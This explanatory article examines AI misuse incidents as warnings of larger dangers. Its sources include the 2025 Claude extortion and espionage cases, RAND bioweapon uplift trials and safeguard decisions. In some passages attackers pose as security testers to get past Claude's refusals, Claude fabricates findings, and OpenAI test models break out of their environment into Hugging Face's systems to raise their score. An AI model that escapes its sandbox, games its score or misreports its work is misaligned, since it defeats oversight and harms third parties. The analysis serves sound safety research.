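# AI misuse in cyberattacks and weapons research as a warning of larger dangers

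## What a misuse incident can and cannot warn of

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. Most publicly known cases involve large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Since early 2024, the companies that run these models have published accounts of people using them for hacking, fraud and propaganda, and of others asking for help with weapons. In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed the best-known case, in which spies used Claude to do most of the work of a hacking campaign.

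When people are caught using AI for attacks, the incident may be a sign of worse dangers to come. Researchers worry about engineered pandemics, attacks that cut off power or water, and AI systems that escape human control. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that cyberattacks alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but could lead to something that does, for example by giving a malicious group the information it needs for a biological weapon. On that view, a break-in that does its victims little harm can still deserve attention, because it is evidence of what particular attackers can now do.

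### Misuse, misalignment and related terms

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the dangers of AI by their cause. In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the system may work exactly as its makers designed it. A criminal who has a chatbot write malicious software is misusing the chatbot. In misalignment, the system acts in ways that its developer and user did not want, and nobody directs the harm. In the plainest example so far, from July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing on cybersecurity broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the models were looking for material that would raise their score.

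Even the people closest to a case can take time to classify it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Grey and Segerie also warn that the categories overlap. For instance, someone who tampers with a model's training commits misuse and may leave behind a misaligned model.

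The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, uses tools and interacts with its surroundings, with relatively little human intervention. If a website is down, a chatbot will suggest things to try, while an agent will log in, read the error records, change a setting and test the site again. An attacker can likewise use an agent to carry out the steps of an attack, rather than only to get advice on them.

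How much such help adds is a question of uplift, the extra harm a person can do with AI compared with the other means at hand. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

The people without AI still have their ordinary tools, such as web search. If an intruder with AI can search fifty computers in the time it would take to search ten without it, U is 5, and if AI makes no difference, U is 1. When people could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

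An experiment can measure uplift by comparing performance with and without AI, but a real attack only shows performance with AI, since nobody can watch the same attacker do the same job without it. When Anthropic judges uplift in its published cases by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, it has to estimate what would have happened without AI.

Dual-use research can serve weapons as well as medicine or defence. Predicting the properties of a pathogen may help to design a treatment, but the same predictions may interest someone who wants a more harmful pathogen. Computer security has the same problem, because defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw, whether to repair it or exploit it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, that this makes harmful requests hard to tell from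 helpful ones. A suspicious question on its own may therefore be poor evidence of a plot.

A warning signal is a public event, harmful or not, that gives evidence of a larger danger to come. If a company blocks an account that has been seeking help with a dangerous pathogen and then publishes the fact, the public learns that somebody tried to get such help. Intelligence services have long kept lists of such signs, a practice called "indications and warning". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) proposes using the same practice to spot a gradual loss of control over AI.

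A warning shot is a limited harm that comes before a catastrophe and could move people to prevent it. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It also gives an older example, the 1979 partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, which changed how Americans saw nuclear risk. Some writers apply the phrase to any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others use it only for disasters with mass deaths.

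### Evidence and political effect

The essayist Gwern has objected that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was writing about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and a commenter quotes the remark under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Some people took the chatbot's behaviour for a warning, while others took it for a small bug that engineers would soon fix. Part of the trouble is that the phrase "warning shot" refers to two different effects. An event has evidential value if it changes what people have reason to believe, and political effect if it changes what governments, companies and the public do.

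An incident is evidence of a danger only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an observer gives even odds that today's models let unskilled people break into well-defended networks. An incident that is four times as likely if they do as if they don't should move the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A swindler using a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email is about as likely either way, so that incident should hardly move the odds, even if the headline is alarming.

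The same incident can also be stronger evidence on some questions than on others. If a company catches a hacking operation halfway through, that is close to proof that somebody tried to use the model for an attack and fair evidence of what the model can do, but weak evidence of how common such attempts are. People disagree about whether it is any evidence of what an AI system might do unasked.

An incident's political effect depends on different things from its value as evidence. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. The definition does not require the event to be good evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another essay there, whose writers favour a halt to the most advanced AI work, gives more detailed conditions.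 The event has to come early enough for people to act, and it has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. The public must blame AI for it, though the writers say that whether AI was really responsible is not critical. The public's anger must also be directed at further AI development rather than lead to demand for more AI in defence.

The essay's examples show that the attention an incident gets can differ widely from how much it reveals about the danger. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the machinery that controls the pipeline, but the operator shut the pipeline down, and the shortages and panic buying that followed drew in the White House. In 2015 a technically more serious attack in Ukraine had cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. It revealed more about whether hackers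 can switch off physical infrastructure, but few people outside the security profession remember it. Even COVID-19, which caused at least 15 million extra deaths, has led to what the essay considers surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. None of these events involved AI agents, so they are evidence about how societies react, not about AI.

Even a warning that everyone believes may change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build AI of human-level generality as a contest in which each developer compares the payoff of leading with the payoff of following. A disaster would harm leader and follower equally, so it lowers both payoffs by the same amount and does not affect the comparison. A warning that raises everyone's estimate of that harm therefore leaves the pressure to hurry unchanged. If a developer thinks its own system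 is safer than its rival's, the warning gives it a reason to go faster. The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, and the paper allows that a shock severe enough to bring in liability rules would change the payoffs themselves.

False alarms and late warnings can both do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in uplift studies, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and they would set the statistical tests accordingly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, worry about false alarms. They write that because experts have not agreed on what "loss of control" means, people may raise the alarm over events that fall short of it, and policy-makers may come to regard the whole danger as speculative.

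### Who can see misuse

The provider, the company that runs the model on its own computers, usually has the best view of an operation in progress. In one study, Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify accounts that were misusing Claude, and matched 13,873 of their actions to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A provider may also see an operation early. Anthropic said of propaganda campaigns that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", as the Florida broadcaster WDBO reported in September 2026.

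A provider sees only what passes through its own service, so it often cannot tell whether malicious code worked or what happened to stolen files. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the study of 832 accounts covers only misuse of Anthropic's models, and that more skilled attackers may deliberately avoid them. The study's figures, such as the 67.3% of accounts that used AI to write malware, therefore describe the people Anthropic caught, who may not resemble attackers in general.

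A provider can also overlook problems on its own service. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's admission of an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. The evidence of such failures can be lost. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that a company may keep a conversation for long only if its safeguards have flagged it as dangerous, and safeguards that fail to stop misuse may also fail to flag it.

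The victim of an attack can see the damage and its own computers' records, but not the attacker's instructions to the model. Hugging Face could tell that its intruder was unusually automated, and went to the police before it knew whose AI was responsible. The public learned whose AI it was only when OpenAI announced it, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

Security firms work for many victims and can recognise the same group in several places. They have difficulty with attribution, which means judging who carried out an attack or whether AI played a real part in it. Bengio and colleagues find that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely establish AI's part with confidence. A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, from something unrelated, or from better detection.

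Governments can draw on secret intelligence that companies lack, but the public seldom learns what they find. Bengio and colleagues note that information on how states use AI is often classified. Many governments also have no routine way to collect reports from others. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses can easily go unrecorded because the usual definitions of an AI incident, including the conference's, require actual consequences such as injury or loss of property. An attack that a provider stops in time does not count, though it may provide as much evidence as one that succeeds.

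All of this assumes that there is a provider. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces) and run it at home, with no account for a company to close and no requests for it to inspect. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. They put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Misuse that providers can observe this year may therefore be possible next year with no provider able to notice it. A lack of reports about open-weight models is also poor evidence that nobody misuses them.

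### Why companies report misuse, and why they hold back

Much of the public record consists of threat reports, in which a company describes misuse that it found on its own service or observed elsewhere. Publishing them benefits the public. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic writes of "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", and hopes that other developers will recognise the same patterns and that governments will get a clearer view of new threats.

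Publishing accounts of misuse also benefits the company. Catching spies makes it look vigilant, and their interest in its model makes the model look powerful. Anthropic has argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, which turns an account of misuse into a reason to buy the product. The accounts can also include accusations against commercial rivals. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities, as Vicens and Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. These benefits don't make the accounts false, but they give readers reason to look hard at claims that flatter the company or hurt its competitors.

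Companies have at least as much reason to stay silent. Admitting that their product helped a criminal is embarrassing and may invite lawsuits. In *Threat report*, the German technology site heise online expressed surprise at how bluntly Anthropic's August 2025 report described the harm, in terms likely to damage the reputation of AI. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Some secrecy protects the public, since a detailed account of an attempt to make a weapon could help the next person who tries.

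The law does little to make AI companies disclose incidents. Booth reports that nothing compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

The company therefore chooses which cases the public sees. Anthropic states that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so nobody can tell from them how common misuse is or whether it is rising. A critic quoted by WDBO objected to a private company making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Outsiders can best test a company's account when it publishes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses and file signatures. Other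 organisations can use these to check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems.

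## First reports and first tests, 2023 to August 2025

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft published two reports about hackers who work for governments. Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 hacking groups. It told OpenAI which activity it had linked to them, and OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups that had been using its models.

| Group | Linked to | Main uses of the models |
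|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Reading up on satellite and radar technology; simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence in Asia; drafting deceptive emails; understanding publicly known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Drafting deceptive emails; help with code; looking for ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools; fixing code; writing messages to trick people |
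| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Most of this is what an office worker might do with a chatbot. Microsoft (2024) compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine, and noted that the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious. Overall, it thought the attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a particularly new technique, and their joint research had found no significant attack that used the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what hackers could already do with public tools that contained no AI.

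Both companies sold these models and had an interest in finding the benefit small. Still, they gave specific examples, and OpenAI said that earlier tests with outside security experts had produced the same result. A bigger weakness is that the search began with groups Microsoft already knew. State hackers have colleagues who can write a script or translate a paper, so a chatbot may help them little. It might help beginners far more, but this kind of search would probably miss them.

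### From advice to operation

Anthropic's 2025 reports described some of those beginners. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) has four main cases. In the one Anthropic thought most novel, a business that sold political propaganda ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided which of other people's posts each account should like, share, answer or ignore. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

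The other three cases involved a developer who wanted to collect leaked passwords for security cameras, a scammer who had Claude polish messages to job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a beginner who built malware well beyond their skill. Anthropic had not confirmed that any of the three succeeded in the real world.

In August the company published a more serious case. A criminal it tracks as GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on a computer, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic (2025) counted at least 17 targets, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) adds that the criminal took data from a defence contractor and a financial institution. The attacks took place within about a month. The criminal demanded between $75,000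 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

Claude helped at every stage. It scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weak points, helped the criminal get into networks and collect passwords, and sorted through the stolen files for anything worth money. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with threats tailored to each victim.

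The criminal set the aim and made the threats. He or she also gave Claude a file of standing instructions, listing preferred methods and target priorities, and misrepresented the purpose of the work. According to Anthropic, the instructions were only a guide, and Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how best to enter a network and which data to take.

Anthropic concluded that a single person with AI could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. That conclusion rests on an estimate of what the same criminal would have managed without Claude. The number of victims is also uncertain. Anthropic's summary describes the criminal as "targeting" 17 organisations, while the full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" them, so the criminal may have broken into fewer than 17. The company did not name the victims or say whether anyone paid, and the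 ransom notes it published were simulations. It gave technical indicators to authorities and partners, but ordinary readers had to take most of the account on trust.

Other people described in the August report seemed to depend completely on AI. A seller in the United Kingdom offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200, but Anthropic thought this person could not have written the important parts alone. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies to earn money for their government. Anthropic's reconstructed examples of their questions include one about what a smiley means. North Korea used to train such workers for years, but Anthropic believed AI had made this training unnecessary.

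If Anthropic was right about these people, they could have done almost none of this without AI. But someone who asks a chatbot for everything may be lazy rather than incapable, and it's hard to tell which from a record of their questions.

Skilled attackers also used Claude. A Chinese group spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets, using Claude for advice, programming and analysis. Anthropic believed the group had broken into large telecommunications companies and government databases. Another case left evidence outside Anthropic's own records. Malicious programs that Claude had written for a Russian-speaking developer appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. The files came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which suggests that somebody was already using them.

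These reports differ greatly from those of February 2024, but the difference may partly reflect how each company searched for misuse. OpenAI and Microsoft had started from known state groups, while Anthropic also searched its own service for suspicious behaviour by any user. The tools had also changed. In early 2024 Claude Code did not exist, and a hacker using a chatbot had to carry out its suggestions by hand.

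### Testing whether AI helps to plan a biological attack

As of March 2024, nobody had reported an example of biological misuse involving AI, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. (By September 2026, biological misuse was one of seven areas of harm in Anthropic's threat report.) Researchers therefore had to rely on experiments.

The American research institute RAND published one of the first tests in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and each wrote a plan for a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and each of the other two teams also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not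 name. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology was feasible, and the security experts judged whether the operation was. RAND combined the two scores into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

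This is a geometric mean, which scores a plan that is weak on one side lower than an ordinary average would. A clever operation is of little use if the biology does not work. For example, one team scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, so its combined score was 2.37 rather than 2.88.

The teams that had a model as well as the internet did slightly worse, averaging 3.30 against 3.52 for those with only the internet. But if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts judged none of the 12 plans satisfactory.

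The teams' comments help explain the result. One model refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. A user of this model said that it "just saves time". The other model answered more readily, but its answers needed so much checking that one team thought the model might have slowed them down.

RAND ran three extra teams with unusual members. Two had practical experience of operations but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15 teams despite having a model. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. Judging by the chat records, this team seems to have owed its score to careful reading of published research, not to the model. Its plan also went through a shorter review, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half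 a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's members mattered more than whether it had AI.

The experiment gave some reassurance about the models of 2023. It compared only four teams without AI to eight with it, and Walsh pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. The models also had their safeguards on, so the result is weak evidence of what they could have contributed without them. The teams did not have to carry out their plans, which RAND expected to be harder than writing them. History supports that expectation. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, and the typical death toll in those was zero.

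OpenAI ran its own study, in which people worked alone to find the information that one scenario required. It found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh reports that critics objected to a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance. Without it, the chatbot's benefit would have counted as significant.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), another RAND publication, later argued that such tests had been too reassuring. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated person. They thought safety assessments relied too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. But they judged only what the models wrote and did not test whether a beginner could use it in a laboratory,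 which researchers did in a 2026 trial with novices.

### Stricter safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic explained that the stricter protections apply to any model that reaches this threshold and to any model the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it.

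For Opus 4, it couldn't do so. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of the two is U, the measure of uplift:

U = 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, and every participant made errors serious enough to ruin the plan, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger.

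The uncertainty in the numbers makes this easier to understand. Anthropic gave both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is a margin of error, the true average for the group without Claude could be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Even if the other group's 63% were exact, U could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3, and the top of that range is past the danger line.

Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 at length found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. On one of two automated tests of long virology tasks, the model's best attempt out of five scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous ability.

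Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company acted early because it wanted the protections ready before it might need them and expected to improve them through use. The protections included classifiers for biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

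OpenAI followed within weeks. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June, predicted that coming models would reach the company's "High" level, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with some relevant training, and said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" from the start. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice that kind of help, and did so again when it took the same precaution with GPT-5. One employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such measures.

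The two decisions show that the developers could no longer be confident their models were safe, which was a change from 2024, but they are not strong evidence that the models were dangerous. They also show that companies can act without waiting for a harmful incident. Acting on a fairly small probability can be reasonable, because a missing safeguard might contribute to a pandemic, while an unnecessary one costs some money and inconveniences some biologists.

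### Two explosions in 2025

Two bombings in the United States that year did involve chatbots, though not biology. On 1 January Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. Seven other people had minor injuries. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reported six days later that police said he had used generative AI to help plan the attack. MPR News (2025) quoted the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, as saying it was the first case he knew of in the country in which ChatGPT had helped somebody to "build a particular device".

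The police had good evidence that Livelsberger asked the questions. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that, the day before he rented the truck, he asked ChatGPT how to get and use explosive materials. He also asked about targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In a statement quoted in SAN's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan attack*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had only given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

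Both statements can be true, because the sheriff was describing what Livelsberger did, while OpenAI was in effect denying that ChatGPT had made him more capable. Nobody showed that he would have failed, or done less damage, if he had used a search engine instead. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about whether ChatGPT's part in the attack was a reason to worry about AI safety, but many agreed that policy was falling behind the technology.

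In the other case, a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May, killing the man who had brought it and injuring four other people. In June federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They did not name the program or show that its answers had made the bomb possible or more powerful. Prosecutors also accused a second man of sending him chemicals.

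Both bombings are good evidence that people planning violence will ask a chatbot, much as they would ask a search engine, but weak evidence that chatbots make them more capable than they would otherwise be.

### The common view in mid-2025

In mid-2025, many people thought that AI assisted attackers but did not replace them. That view fairly described state hackers who wanted a translation, and a bomber who might have found the same answers with a search engine. It fit the August extortion case less well, because Claude had done so much of the work itself. Still, a person had chosen the crime, supplied the methods and made the threats. Anthropic described the AI as "both a technical consultant and active operator".

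## The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and the dispute over it

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had used Claude Code, the programming agent also used in the August extortion case, to attack about 30 organisations. The company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was responsible. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described what the company believed was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Within days, several security researchers dismissed the report as marketing.

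Anthropic first noticed the activity in mid-September. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, later told a congressional hearing that this was within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), one of the company's automatic detection systems flagged the activity and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

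The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four and said the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the hackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

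Four break-ins out of 30 targets would be a success rate of about 13%. Some news stories did not match Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by claiming that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* interpreted Anthropic as saying it had prevented the attack.

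Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had seen misuse change over the year. In March hackers were copying answers out of a chatbot, and after Claude Code came out they used it to write their programs faster. Klein called the September campaign "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". Anthropic considered it a step beyond the extortion case because it was larger and people intervened much less often.

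### What Claude did and what people decided

Before attacking anyone, the operators wrote a program that could run Claude with little supervision and connect it to other software, mostly free tools that security professionals use to test networks. Klein said that writing the program was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. The group relied very little on malware of its own. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

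People did almost all of the work in the first phase. They chose a target and entered it into their program. They also posed as security testers and hid the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. Murray (2025) asked Claude Code directly for a hacking program, and it bluntly refused (*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

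In the second phase Claude surveyed the targets' computer systems, working on several organisations at once and keeping separate notes on each. At one organisation the group broke into, Claude mapped the internal network, picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases, and reported back. Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next step.

Claude next looked for a weakness it could use to break in, wrote code to exploit it and tested whether the code worked. An operator read the results and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In one example from Anthropic, these steps and Claude's first look around inside the network took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

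In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network, worked out which systems each one opened, and used them to reach further into the network. People reviewed what it had collected and decided whether Claude should enter especially sensitive systems.

Anthropic reported that Claude acted most independently in the fifth phase, the theft of data. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, copied account details, created a hidden account to get back in, and sorted the stolen material by its intelligence value. In Anthropic's second example, which comes from this phase, Claude worked for two to six hours, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. But in the list of steps, Claude downloads the results before the operator approves anything, so the operator may have been deciding what to keep after the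 data had already left the victim's database.

The sixth phase was record-keeping, which Claude did throughout the campaign. Anthropic mentions no human decisions in this phase. The notes let operators resume work after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, closing the group's Claude accounts would not have removed the spies from the victims' networks, and Anthropic could not have seen what they did next.

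In a shorter post with the same title as the full report, Anthropic estimated that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

Claude also made many mistakes. According to the full report, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might claim to have entered an internal system when it had not. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

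Murray suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. They may have contributed, but Anthropic also interrupted the campaign within a few weeks, and some of the other attempts might have succeeded with more time. Nobody outside the group can tell whether 13% is a poor result, because there is no figure for how often it succeeds without AI.

### What "80 to 90%" measures

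Much of the dispute was about Anthropic's claim that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The company and its employees have described this figure in several ways.

| Source | What the AI did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report, summary | "tactical operations" |
| Full report, main text | "all tactical work", with people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
| Shorter post | "the campaign" |
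| Klein, in The Wall Street Journal | The attack |
| Graham, speaking to Congress | Work that people previously had to do |
| Graham, in written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

A share of tasks and a share of effort could be very different quantities. A task might be trying one password or choosing which government ministry to spy on. Effort might mean hours, the number of actions or their difficulty. Anthropic wrote that it had analysed the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it did not define a unit or show how it arrived at a percentage.

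The two examples in the full report allow a rough check by clock time:

human share = human time ÷ (human time + AI time)

For the break-in, the smallest possible human share comes from pairing two minutes of human work with four hours of AI work. The largest comes from pairing ten minutes with one hour:

2 ÷ (2 + 240) ≈ 1%

10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

The theft of data gives almost the same range:

5 ÷ (5 + 360) ≈ 1%

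20 ÷ (20 + 120) ≈ 14%

These are the extremes. If short jobs needed short reviews and long jobs needed long ones, humans accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the time. By that measure, Claude probably did around 95% of the work in these two examples, which is more than Anthropic claimed for the campaign as a whole. Anthropic must have measured something other than time or included human work that the examples leave out.

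People certainly did some of the preparation. Suppose Claude spent ten hours on each of 30 targets and an operator spent half an hour on each. Humans would account for 5% of the total hours. If the group had also spent 100 hours writing the program, the human share would rise to 28%. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published how long the preparation took, but they show how much the human share depends on whether preparation is counted.

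Checking Claude's work for mistakes must have taken time too. Anthropic wrote that the operators had to validate "all claimed results", which is hard to do in two to ten minutes unless the checks were very light or happened outside the time Anthropic counted. Claude presumably spent some of its hours waiting for ordinary scanning tools to finish, and a human hacker would have had to wait just as long.

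The human share of the work would be close to zero if it were measured in actions instead of minutes. If a break-in involved five human decisions and 2,000 requests to Claude, people would account for a quarter of 1% of the actions.

Anthropic's other estimate is easier to interpret. Klein and Graham both said the work would have needed a team of about ten people, and Graham compared Claude to such a team working under one human operator. An operator who does the work of ten people has a labour uplift, U, of about 10. However, Graham called the estimate preliminary, nobody timed the same group without Claude, and the estimate does not seem to include the people who wrote the program.

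Time and labour don't measure how important a decision was. A judge may take ten minutes to sign a search warrant that the police then spend eight hours carrying out. The judge contributed only 2% of the total time, but the search could not have happened without the signature. The operators of GTG-1002's campaign had the same kind of control because they chose the targets and decided when to break in.

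If the operators approved everything Claude proposed, their few minutes of review made little difference to the result. Anthropic has not published how often they refused or told Claude to do something else. Klein gave The Wall Street Journal some typical responses, including "Don't continue" and a question about whether Claude was sure, so at least some of the reviews were real.

#### The evidence from speed

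Anthropic originally claimed in its shorter post that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first version overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds or more, which made the attack look more spectacular.

Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing instructions, so it is good evidence that a program was sending them. It is weaker evidence that Claude was deciding what to do next. One paragraph of the full report describes Claude as the coordinator, which divided an attack into tasks for other copies of itself. The next paragraph describes Claude as an engine inside a larger system, and says the system's logic tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If the operators wrote that logic in advance, they did some of the planning that appears to be Claude's.

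### The case against the report

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published nothing outsiders could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report had "no indicators of compromise" and that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to its article, which also appeared on Digitpatrox as *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*.

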